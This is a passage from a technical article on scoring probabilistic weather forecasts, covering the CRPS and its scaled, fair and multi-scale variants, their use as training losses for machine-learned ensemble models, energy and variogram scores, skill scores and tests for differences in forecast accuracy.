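An ideal forecast might have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C on an island and 5 °C at an inland station, with an expected CRPS of 0.28 °C on the island and 2.82 °C inland. Forecaster A issues the ideal forecast inland but doubles the standard deviation on the island, which adds 0.046 °C to her expected score there. Forecaster B issues the ideal forecast on the island but overstates the standard deviation inland by 30%, which adds 0.055 °C. A has the lower (better) average CRPS over the two places, although her error is far larger relative to the variability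 of the weather where she made it.

Bolin and Wallin found an extreme case in counts of pedestrians on 227 streets in Stockholm. They fitted a regression model to the daily counts and computed the CRPS for each street. Leaving out the 20 or so streets with the highest expected counts halved the mean CRPS, so fewer than a tenth of the streets contributed about as much to the total score as all the others together.

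They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in location or spread, measured relative to the true spread, costs the same whatever that spread is. The logarithmic score has this property. The CRPS doesn't, and neither does squared error, for which the cost grows with the square of the spread. To get the property without requiring a density, they propose the scaled CRPS, which with lower scores better is

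scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's spread, and the second penalizes a larger spread. Under this score, A's doubling of the spread adds 0.137 and B's 30% inflation adds 0.023, so B now ranks ahead of A. Both figures would be the same at any other station.

The scaled CRPS is strictly proper. Up to an additive constant, it is half of CRPS/h + log h, where h is the CRPS that the forecaster would expect if her forecast were right. If an honest report has expected CRPS e, any other report has a larger expected CRPS, because the CRPS is itself strictly proper. The expected value of CRPS/h + log h for that other report is therefore greater than e/h + log h, which is smallest when h = e, as it is for an honest report. Meteorologists often divide the CRPS by the score of a baseline forecast instead, which generally gives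 an improper score.

In simulations, the difference affected which model ranked first. Bolin and Wallin generated 500 series of 600 values whose variability changed over time, and compared the true model with versions that had a slightly wrong spread. The mean CRPS ranked the true model first considerably less often than the logarithmic score or the scaled CRPS, which performed almost identically. All three scores are proper, so each would rank the true model first given enough data, but the weighting matters when data are limited or every candidate is wrong.

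Bolin and Wallin themselves point out that the CRPS's weighting can be desirable. If a model predicts the number of disease cases in each county, the counts in populous counties have more spread, so a scale-invariant score would give a person in a small county more weight than one in a large county. Similarly, an electricity company that loses money for every degree of error should care most about the places with large errors.

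Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, defend the CRPS as a summary of economic value. They start from the link between the Brier score and the losses of users whose costs of protection are evenly spread. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, so it covers users with concerns ranging from frost to heat. Where the weather varies more, more thresholds are in doubt and more users have something at stake. Palmer and Richardson therefore equate the skill of ECMWF's ensemble, measured as its improvement in CRPS over climatology, with the share of a perfect forecast's value that users obtain. They report that this skill doubled in 15 years for rainfall in Europe. By their reasoning, if perfect forecasts were worth €100 billion, a rise in skill from 0.1 to 0.2 would be worth another €10 billion. The argument gives the CRPS a clear meaning, but real users aren't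 spread evenly over costs and thresholds, so the euro figures are more an illustration than an estimate.

The scaled CRPS also divides by zero when the forecast has no spread. It therefore can't score single-value forecasts or an ensemble in which all 50 runs stay dry, which happens often. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm, which also changes the matching division, but they leave the choice of constant open.

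Du complains that converting wind speed to wind power can change the rankings. This results from the same feature, since equal differences in wind speed do not correspond to equal differences in power. It makes sense to score the quantity the user cares about, which is power for someone who sells electricity, but a national weather service has no single user, so its choice of scale is somewhat arbitrary.

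### Misses far in the tail

If the outcome lies far from the centre of a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the CRPS is close to the absolute error minus σ/√π, so it grows linearly with the error, while the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error. The table compares forecasts centred on 20 °C with standard deviations of 1 and 4 °C.

| Outcome | CRPS, sd 1 °C | CRPS, sd 4 °C | Logarithmic, sd 1 °C | Logarithmic, sd 4 °C |
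|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 2.44 | 1.79 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 26 °C | 5.44 | 3.98 | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| 30 °C | 9.44 | 7.76 | 50.9 | 5.4 |

The forecaster with a standard deviation of 4 °C gave a 0.6% chance of 30 °C or more. The other gave it a chance of less than one in 10²², effectively ruling it out, yet her CRPS is only about a fifth worse. Her logarithmic score is more than nine times as high.

The CRPS also penalizes understating a small risk only lightly, because the Brier score's weakness with rare events recurs at every threshold in the tail. Critics therefore want the logarithmic score used alongside the CRPS, if not in place of it. *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation* compares the two and a third proper score on retrospective decadal forecasts of global mean temperature. It says all three may be useful but favours the logarithmic score, partly because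 that score has an immediate interpretation.

Defenders of the CRPS usually reply that its mild penalty protects the evaluation against bad data. If a faulty sensor once reports 30 °C, the logarithmic score of an otherwise excellent forecaster may never recover, and a comparison based on it will favour whoever issued the widest distributions. Bolin and Wallin agree that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers when forecasts are normal, though not in general. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, both scores grow linearly as the observation moves away from the forecast. They also propose a robust CRPS, which caps every distance in E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′| at a fixed limit, and show that it remains proper. In a simulation with 100 observations, adding a large random error to one of them increased the chance of choosing the wrong model with every score, but the increase was smaller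 for the scores with a limit.

Whether this protection is useful depends on what the outliers are. A broken thermometer and a record heatwave both appear in a data set as values far from the forecast. An evaluator who suspects a broken thermometer has reason to prefer the CRPS or even its robust version. An evaluator who wants to know which model predicts heatwaves needs the logarithmic score or a CRPS that gives more weight to high thresholds.

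## Scoring ensembles and whole weather maps

A weather model produces a few dozen runs, each a map of the whole globe. The CRPS compares a predictive distribution with an outcome, so an evaluator has to score the distribution using only this small sample from it. The evaluator also has to score whole maps, on which the values at neighbouring places depend on one another.

### Standard and fair scores

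Suppose four model runs give maximum temperatures of 18, 20, 21 and 25 °C, and the outcome is 23 °C. The distance formula for the CRPS needs only the members. With M members x₁, …, x_M it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The members lie 5, 3, 2 and 2 °C from the outcome, an average of 3 °C. The six pairs of members lie 2, 3, 7, 1, 5 and 4 °C apart, a total of 22 °C. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the spread term is 44/32 = 1.375 °C and the score is 3 − 1.375 = 1.625 °C. The fair CRPS divides the same 44 by 2M(M − 1) = 24 instead of 2M² = 32, which gives a spread term of 1.833 °C and a score of 1.167 °C.

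The standard version treats the four runs as the whole forecast, with a CDF that jumps by a quarter at each run. The fair version treats them as four draws from the distribution the model would produce with infinitely many runs. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on Google DeepMind's machine-learned ensemble of the same name, describes the standard version as an estimate of the score of a finite ensemble, and the fair version as an estimate of the score in the limit of an infinite one.

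The standard version makes small ensembles look worse because its double sum pairs each run with itself, at a distance of zero. If two different runs lie D apart on average, the average over all M² pairs is only (1 − 1/M)D. The formula then subtracts too little for the spread, so the score is too high by D/(2M) on average. Dividing by M(M − 1) instead of M² corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different runs.

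The table shows the size of the effect when the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 °C. The second and third columns give the average scores of a perfect ensemble, whose members come from that distribution. The last column gives the members' standard deviation that produces the best average standard score when they are normally distributed with the correct mean.

| Members | Standard CRPS | Fair CRPS | Spread with the best standard score |
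|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.13 | 0.76 °C |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.25 °C |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.65 °C |
| 50 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.92 °C |

Thus the standard CRPS of a small ensemble rewards overconfidence, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes. The CRPS is still proper, but the stepped CDF of four runs poorly represents the distribution the model implies, and narrowing the ensemble partly compensates for that.

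Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson introduced fair scores in 2013, and Ferro developed the idea in a 2014 paper. A score is fair if it favours, on average, ensembles whose members behave as though they came from the same distribution as the observation. Similarly, a proper score favours, on average, a stated distribution that matches the observation's. ECMWF's researchers take the formula for the fair CRPS from Ferro's paper and a 2019 paper by Leutbecher on the effect of ensemble size.

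The correction depends on the score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) examines the logarithmic score of a normal distribution fitted to the members, and finds that the uncorrected version favours ensembles with too much spread, whereas the uncorrected CRPS favours too little. The corrected version is fair only if the members are normally distributed, while the fair CRPS works for any distribution.

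### The fair Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, code each run as 1 if the event happens in it and 0 if it doesn't, and put these numbers into the fair formula. If the event happens in i of the M runs, the result is

fair Brier score = (i/M − y)² − i(M − i)/(M²(M − 1))

In the example, one of the four runs exceeds 22 °C, and so does the outcome. The standard Brier score is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Subtracting the correction of 3/48 = 0.0625 gives a fair score of 0.5.

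The fair Brier score is the probability that two different runs picked at random are both wrong. Here three of the four runs are wrong, so both runs are wrong in three of the six possible pairs, which gives 0.5. If the model gives the event a probability p in each independent run and the event happens, two runs are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², which is the Brier score of p. The standard version also pairs each run with itself, and such a pair is wrong with the higher probability 1 − p.

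Integrating this over all thresholds shows that the fair CRPS is the average distance from the outcome to the interval between two members, taken over all pairs. The outcome of 23 °C lies 3 °C from the interval 18–20, 2 °C from both 18–21 and 20–21, and inside the other three intervals, where the distance is zero. The average is 7/6 ≈ 1.167 °C, as before.

The correction in a fair score is right only on average over many forecasts, so the score is a poor measure of any single forecast. For example, an ensemble with three right runs out of four gets a fair Brier score of 0, the same as one with all four right.

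The fair CRPS also requires independent members. Two runs at −50 and 100 °C would get a fair CRPS of 0 every day, because the outcome always lies between them. Independent runs won't consistently fall on opposite sides of the outcome, but a statistical correction that adjusts all members together could learn to make them do so. GenCast's evaluation used the standard score for a related reason, since its runs reuse a limited set of initial states, which the fair version does not allow for.

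A comparison of two models with 8 and 50 runs should use the fair version, provided that the runs are independent, because the standard version would penalise the first model for having fewer runs. The standard version is the right one for measuring how well users did with the raw frequencies of a published 50-member ensemble, since those users had 50 runs, not infinitely many.

### The CRPS as a training loss

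The correction gained practical importance when researchers began to train weather models on the CRPS. The first machine-learned weather models were trained to make a single forecast with a small squared error. Lang and Magnusson observe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that these models' maps tend to be overly smooth. A model that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it forecast the storm and once where the storm was, so it can get a smaller squared error by blurring the storm.

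Training on the CRPS lets a model put the storm in different places in different runs. The developers take a past state of the atmosphere from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They run the neural network forward several times, usually by six hours, with different random numbers fed into it each time. Then they compute the CRPS of this small ensemble at every place and for every variable, average the results, and adjust the network's parameters to lower the average. With i running over all combinations of variable, height and place, and weights aᵢ, the loss for one date is

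L = average over i of aᵢ × CRPS(members at i, outcome at i)

The ensemble has to be small because each extra run costs memory and time, and developers often use only two members. With two members the standard CRPS would teach the model a spread 62% too small, by the calculation in the table above. The fair version avoids this. For members a and b it is

(|a − y| + |b − y| − |a − b|)/2

If a equals y, the other two terms in this formula cancel and the loss is zero whatever the value of b. With more members, the same happens when all but one match the outcome. In theory, the right distribution still has the lowest average loss over many cases. But these networks train with rounded numbers, which makes exact matches more likely, and the remaining member can then drift without penalty.

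Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore introduced an almost fair CRPS, which is a weighted average of the fair and the standard versions:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × standard CRPS

They set α to 0.95, which gives 0.95 × 1.167 + 0.05 × 1.625 = 1.190 °C for the four runs above. With two members, one exactly right and the other 10 °C off, the fair loss is 0 and the almost fair loss is 0.125 °C, so the almost fair loss falls slightly as the second member moves closer to the observed value. The almost fair loss is slightly biased, however, because the spread that minimizes its expected value for a two-member normal ensemble is about 5% too small.

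### Three models and their results

ECMWF trained AIFS-CRPS, its 229-million-parameter model, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then on its own operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. One version has a grid spacing of about 110 km and was trained with four ensemble members, and the other has a spacing of about 30 km and was trained with two. Lang and colleagues compared the model's 50-member forecasts up to 15 days ahead with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better for most upper-air variables.

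It did worse in the stratosphere, where the loss gave little weight to errors. The finer version's rain forecasts were better than the physics-based ones for about eight days and worse towards the end of the forecast. For several variables outside the tropics, its ensemble members also spread too widely. Lang and colleagues suspect that the starting states caused the excess spread, because ECMWF had sized their perturbations for the physics-based model, which has larger errors.

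*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained on the fair CRPS with two members and no remedy for the gap. FGN combines four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, and each network supplies 14 members of a 56-member ensemble. All the randomness in each forecast step comes from 32 random numbers. On data for 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, which had already beaten ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. The average of FGN's tropical cyclone tracks was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. The ensemble members are not fully independent because each network supplies an equal share, so Alet and colleagues reported the standard CRPS instead of the fair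 one.

NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss during training because the fair CRPS sometimes made training unstable early on. Training began with the standard CRPS and 16 ensemble members, enough to keep the score's bias small, and later switched to the fair CRPS with two members and then four. On forecasts for 2020, the model beat the physics-based ensemble and came close to GenCast. It computes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one graphics processor, roughly 60 times as fast as the physics-based model, though the two run on different hardware and grids.

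| Model | Training loss | Members in training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS (ECMWF) | Almost fair CRPS | 4 or 2 | 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables |
| FGN (Google DeepMind) | Fair CRPS | 2 | 6.5% better than GenCast on average |
| FourCastNet 3 (NVIDIA) | Standard CRPS, then fair, for places and for wave patterns | 16, then 2, then 4 | Better than the physics-based ensemble, close to GenCast |

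The three teams tested on different years and against different baselines, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. AIFS-CRPS still depends on physics-based forecasting, because it trains on and starts from atmospheric states estimated by ECMWF's physics-based system.

A good CRPS is weaker evidence of a model's quality if the model was trained on the CRPS. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) instead measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. They compared CRPS-trained ensembles with generative models of the same size and computing budget on four simulated systems, including turbulent flow and chemical reactions. Generative models, such as GenCast, learn to turn noise into a forecast in many small steps. The CRPS-trained ensembles usually came closer to the stated coverage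 than generative models that work on compressed data, and they were much faster. Generative models that worked on the full data had similar coverage to the ensembles but were slower still.

ECMWF's model, named AIFS ENS, began running operationally on 1 July 2025, producing 51 forecasts at a time alongside the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 replaced the first version on 12 May 2026 and issues forecasts four times a day. ECMWF also runs experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead with a related model, AIFS-SUBS. It announced them in December 2026 and reports that the model matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. Google DeepMind publishes tropical cyclone forecasts from an experimental extension of FGN, and NVIDIA has released the code of FourCastNet 3.

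### Why an average over places misses patterns

All these losses average the CRPS over places, so they score each place separately. Suppose two towns in a river valley always get the same amount of rain, either 10 mm or 20 mm. One ensemble has a run with 10 mm in both towns and a run with 20 mm in both. A second ensemble has the same numbers shuffled between the runs, so that in each run one town gets 10 mm and the other 20 mm. The table gives both ensembles' scores, computed with the standard formulas, for a day when each town got 10 mm. The last column is the energy score, which the next part defines.

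| Ensemble | Run 1 | Run 2 | CRPS at each town | CRPS for the average of the towns | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 10 and 10 | 20 and 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Shuffled | 10 and 20 | 20 and 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Both ensembles get the same CRPS at each town, whatever the weather. But the shuffled ensemble always forecasts an average of 15 mm for the valley, which never happens, and a river manager who relied on it would miss every flood. Bonev and colleagues make the same point about global forecasts. If you shuffle the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every grid point, each map becomes physically impossible, but the averaged CRPS doesn't change.

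The averaged CRPS is still proper, because no forecast can expect to score better than the true distribution. It is not strictly proper, because the shuffled ensemble has the same expected score as the true one. The conclusion that averaging loses the propriety of the CRPS therefore goes slightly too far.

This makes FGN's results surprising, since its loss contains nothing about spatial patterns. Alet and colleagues checked them by averaging the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide and scoring the averages. FGN's area averages had a CRPS 8.7% better than GenCast's. They conjecture that this is because a single set of 32 random numbers drives all 87 million values on the output map. The network can't vary each place separately, so the easiest way to get every place right may be to get the relations between places right too. A drawback of this constraint is that some of FGN's humidity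 maps show faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid.

Other networks don't produce spatial detail automatically. In *IRENE*, Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on radar images of rain over Italy, using the almost fair CRPS with ten members. Its CRPS was better than that of an established extrapolation method and an earlier neural network at every lead time up to two hours, but its maps steadily lost fine detail with lead time. Adding a second network that learns to tell forecast maps from real ones restored the detail, but produced too much of it at long lead times.

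### The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. It replaces the distance between two numbers with the distance between two maps:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each place. With a single place, the energy score is the CRPS. After the 10 mm day, the coherent runs lie 0 and 14.1 mm from the outcome, an average of 7.07, and the spread term is 3.54, so they score 3.5. The shuffled runs each lie 10 mm away and have the same spread term, so they score 6.5. Dividing by M(M − 1) instead of M² in the spread term gives a fair energy score, which *STIPP* (2026), a system that corrects forecasts for the French Alps, uses along with the fair CRPS.

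The energy score is strictly proper, so shuffling always worsens the score on average. Pinson and Tastu pointed out in 2013 that the difference can be very small. The average squared distance between a forecast map and the outcome is the sum of the average squared errors at each place, so it doesn't depend on the correlation between places. Correlation affects the energy score only because the score takes the square root of each squared distance before averaging.

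Suppose the temperatures in two towns are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C and have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the expected scores of forecasts that have the correct distribution for each town but differ in the correlation between the towns. The last column is the variogram score, explained below.

| Correlation in the forecast | Expected energy score | Expected variogram score |
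|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 0.843 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 0.868 | 0.534 |

Treating the two towns as unrelated worsens the energy score by only 3%, and forecasting a correlation of 0.5 worsens it by 0.6%. The score tends to be even less sensitive to such errors with thousands of grid points, because the distance between two maps then varies little from one pair of runs to the next. The first example gave a much larger difference because its two ensembles disagreed as sharply as possible.

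### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed a more sensitive score in 2015. It compares the size of the differences between places:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over pairs of places, wᵢⱼ is a weight that usually favours nearby pairs, and p is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. The table uses p = 1 and a single pair. If the correlation is 0.8, the two towns' temperatures differ by 0.50 °C on average. A forecast that treats them as unrelated implies an average difference of 1.13 °C, and its expected score is 3.7 times that of the correct forecast.

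The drawback of this sensitivity is that the variogram score ignores everything except the size of the differences. A forecast that is 5 °C too warm everywhere gets the same score as one without that error. So does a forecast that is too cold in the north and too warm in the south, if the differences have the right size but the wrong sign. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and an evaluator also needs the CRPS or the energy score. The sum of two proper scores is proper, and it is strictly proper if either of them is.

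### Training on patterns

Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, tested whether a model does better when trained on a score that covers the whole map. They trained one network design, with a grid spacing of about 110 km, on three losses: the almost fair CRPS, the fair energy score over the whole globe, and an energy score for each grid point and its 16 nearest neighbours plus a tenth of the global score. The third loss includes the global score because the neighbourhood score can't detect errors in the relation between distant places.

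In eight-member forecasts for 2022, the choice of training score made no noticeable difference outside the tropics. In the tropics, training on the neighbourhood score worked best, and training on the global energy score worked somewhat worse than training on the CRPS. The ranking stayed the same when the forecasts were judged by the energy scores instead of the CRPS, so the model trained on the global energy score did worst even by that score.

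In a second set of experiments, they compared twelve losses by how well the forecasts reproduced the strength of small and large features on the map. The single-scale CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small features poorly. Every loss that treated scales separately did better, and the weight given to small scales mattered at least as much as the choice of score. They used small networks and short training, and think larger models might narrow these differences.

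The multi-scale CRPS is one such loss. It smooths each map with filters about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km wide, then takes the differences between successive smoothed maps to separate large, medium and small weather features. It computes the CRPS at every place for each of the resulting layers. Smoothing mixes neighbouring places, so the shuffled forecasts no longer get the same score as the coherent ones, as with the average over the two towns. FourCastNet 3 similarly breaks each map into waves of different lengths and adds the CRPS of each wave's strength to the CRPS at each place.

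ECMWF has adopted this approach in version 2 of AIFS ENS, which replaces the almost fair CRPS with a multi-scale loss, according to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*. In the first version, the developers had to blur the starting state at each step to stop small errors from building up. The new loss made the blurring unnecessary.

### Paths through time

The CRPS also scores each moment separately. A forecast may have the right distribution of pressure and wind at every hour and still get the order of events wrong, and a score for whole sequences must detect such errors. Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, treat a forecast as a path through time and describe it by its signature, an infinite list of integrals along the path.

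The first entries are the net change in each variable. The next ones reflect the order in which the variables changed. Suppose the pressure falls by one unit and the wind rises by one unit. The net changes are the same whichever comes first, but the integral of the pressure change with respect to the wind is −1 if the pressure falls first and 0 if the wind rises first. It is −1 in the first case because the pressure has already fallen while the wind rises. Later entries record more complicated patterns.

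Nobody can write down an infinite list, but a computer can calculate the inner product of two signatures by solving a differential equation. This number, K, measures how similar two paths are. The score of a forecast F for an observed path o is

E K(X, X′) − 2 E K(X, o)

Here X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast. The score has the same structure as the energy score, but it uses similarity instead of distance, so the signs are reversed. The signature alone doesn't depend on where a path starts or how fast it moves, so Dodson and Dutta add a starting point at zero and the time of each observation. They prove that the score is then strictly proper, under some technical conditions on the paths.

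They used it to compare existing physics-based and machine-learned ensembles, and report that it separates the models well. They also trained a small network on it, which beat climatology for paths of up to fifteen time steps. Climatology is much easier to beat than the best physics-based ensemble, which other models have beaten, so the experiment shows that the score can train a weather model but not that it trains a better one than the CRPS does. As they define it for evaluation, the score is computed on the path at one latitude and longitude. Its global average would stay the same if whole paths were shuffled between places, so an evaluator would still need a spatial score to catch that error.

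## Skill against a baseline and tests of differences

Brier scores from places with different climates aren't comparable, so meteorologists usually report skill, which measures a forecaster's mean score against that of a baseline forecast for the same cases:

skill score = 1 − (mean score ÷ mean score of the baseline)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill. The formula assumes that a perfect forecast scores 0. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that the logarithmic score of a density has no best possible value, so a skill score based on it is uninformative.

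Brier's forecaster scored 0.19 on ten occasions, three of them rainy. Her skill depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Skill of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30%, the observed frequency | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Always 20%, a frequency that past records might suggest | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Always 0% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The first baseline uses the outcomes themselves, so it is slightly harder to beat than the second. The third is weak, so the same forecasts look much better against it.

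The choice of baseline can change the sign of a skill score. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecasting system has a mean Brier score of 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale. Always forecasting 30% scores 0.21, so the system's skill against climatology is −0.43. Forecasting a 100% chance of rain on a random 30% of days and 0% on the rest scores 0.42, so the system's skill against that baseline is +0.29. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a system should have to beat the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant probability.

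Climatology is a severe baseline for small ensembles. If ten runs are random draws from the climate, and the forecast probability is the fraction of runs in which the event occurs, sampling error makes the expected Brier score 10% worse than that of climatology, a skill of −0.10. Some meteorologists therefore use random ensembles of the same size as the baseline instead.

Wheatcroft also objects that uncertainty about the starting state of the atmosphere puts a perfect score out of reach, so a skill of 0.3 doesn't mean that forecasters could still gain the other 0.7. His other objection is that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two equally good systems make independent, normally distributed errors on N occasions, the expected skill of one against the other, measured by squared error, is 1 − N/(N − 2). That is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100, whereas the difference between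 their scores averages zero. He recommends reporting the difference. Skill scores are still useful to readers who don't know what a Brier score of 0.19 means, but the tests described below all use differences.

### Why a skill score can reward hedging

Dividing a proper score by a baseline's score can make it improper. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the baseline always forecasts 30%, and an evaluator averages skill scores calculated separately for each day. The baseline's Brier score is 0.49 on a rainy day and 0.09 on a dry one, so after the division an error on a dry day counts more than five times as much as the same error on a rainy day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a skill of −0.76 if she reports 70%. Her best report is 30%, which gives her a skill of 0 whether or not it rains.

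Murphy (1973), in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, compared this kind of score with a collective score, which averages over a set of forecasts before dividing. He showed that both are improper, but that the first may encourage considerable hedging and the collective score generally only a little. Some incentive remains because evaluators often take the baseline frequency from the same days they are scoring, so the outcomes affect the divisor. If a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain on each of ten independent days, her best report under the collective score is about 27%, leaving out sets of ten days that are all wet or all dry, for which the skill score is undefined. Over 100 days it is 29.6%, which fits Murphy's finding that the collective score is approximately strictly proper from about 100 forecasts.

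If the baseline's long-run score comes from other years, the divisor is constant and the skill score is as proper as the Brier score. The problem also disappears when an evaluator compares two systems by a single overall skill score on the same cases, because both have the same divisor and so rank as they would by mean score. The problem is serious when someone averages many skill scores from small samples, such as one for each station and month, or tunes a model to improve such an average.

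### Skill that comes from the climate

Suppose it rains on 80% of days at a coastal station and 20% of days at an inland one. A forecaster who always says 80% for the coast and 20% for the inland station has a Brier score of 0.16 at both. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of days from the two stations, it rains on 50% of the pooled days, so the baseline of always saying 50% scores 0.25 and the forecaster appears to have a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Her skill is 0 against each station's own frequency, because she forecasts that frequency every day.

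Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this effect on an imaginary planet with two islands. The temperature on each island varied randomly around that island's mean, and the forecasts were random draws from the same local climate. The event was a temperature above a fixed threshold halfway between the two means. The measured skill rose as the islands' climates moved apart, although the forecasts contained no information about the day's weather. With the means one standard deviation above and below the threshold, the pooled Brier skill score is about 0.46. Real improvements also become harder to see, because a mediocre forecast already scores close to perfect.

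Pooling winter with summer, or day with night, has the same effect. Calculating the baseline separately for each place and season removes the false skill at the two stations, but places with more uncertain weather still dominate the total. Suppose the baseline scores 0.25 at a station where the forecasts have a skill of 0.4, and 0.02 at a dry station where they have none. Adding up the scores gives a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.27 = 0.37, although the average of the two stations' skills is 0.20.

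Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how often yes-or-no forecasts are right after allowing for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

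Averaging local skill scores has its own drawback, because the ratio at a dry station with few events can be far off, and one bad value can distort the average. An alternative is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local 90th percentile. Hamill and Juras also advise evaluators to check first that their method gives a climatological forecast a skill of zero.

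Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* that skill measured with the CRPS can also be fictitious if the baseline pools outcomes from all seasons. The leading machine-learned and physics-based models beat a seasonal climatology for near-surface temperature and wind only up to about ten days ahead.

### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

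Suppose two systems forecast rain two days ahead for the same 365 days. System A has a mean Brier score of 0.180 and system B has 0.191. If the daily scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each mean has a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the gap of 0.011. Comparing the gap with these standard errors is misleading, because both systems do badly on the same difficult days. If their daily scores have a correlation of 0.92, the daily differences have a standard deviation of only 0.10. *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025) therefore reports uncertainty only for differences between scores.

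The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the usual test in 1995. It works as follows:

1. For each day, subtract B's score from A's to get a difference dₜ.
2. Average the n differences. Here the mean is −0.011.
3. Estimate the long-run variance, σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁). Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart, and h is the number of days ahead.
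4. Compute t = √n × mean difference ÷ σ. If the systems are equally good and n is large, t roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

The covariances account for overlap between forecasts. A forecast made on Monday for Wednesday and one made on Tuesday for Thursday are both affected by unexpected weather on Wednesday, so their errors tend to be related. For ideal forecasts made h days ahead, this relationship disappears when the forecasts are more than h − 1 days apart, and *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) uses this cutoff.

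If successive differences in the example have a correlation of 0.3, then σ² = 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.016 and t = −1.66, with a p-value of about 10%. Ignoring the correlation would give t = −2.10 and a p-value of about 4%, and the evaluator would wrongly report a significant difference. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses a shortcut that replaces n with an effective sample size, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between successive differences. In the example, this reduces 365 days to 197 and gives t = −1.54. The shortcut is more cautious here because it assumes that the correlation fades gradually over many days instead of stopping after one.

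The test's weak point is its variance estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this estimate can often be negative for forecasts several steps ahead, which makes t meaningless. The Newey–West estimator, a common solution, gives less weight to covariances between more distant days and can't be negative. Strong dependence is harder to handle. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test then loses power and may fail to show that a good forecast beats even a naive one.

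Resampling avoids the formula for the variance. In a block bootstrap, the evaluator draws blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, until they make up a series as long as the original, and computes its mean difference. She repeats this many times and finds the range that contains 95% of the results. Using whole blocks preserves the dependence between neighbouring days, but the evaluator has to choose their length. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026), which presents a software package, tries several lengths and recommends reporting the largest p-value.

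Gneiting and colleagues use a permutation test instead. If two models are equally good, swapping their scores shouldn't matter, so they randomly flip the sign of whole blocks of score differences. They then count how many of 1,000 such series have a mean difference as extreme as that of the original series. Their data contain two forecasts a day, so they use blocks of 2k forecasts when forecasting k days ahead.

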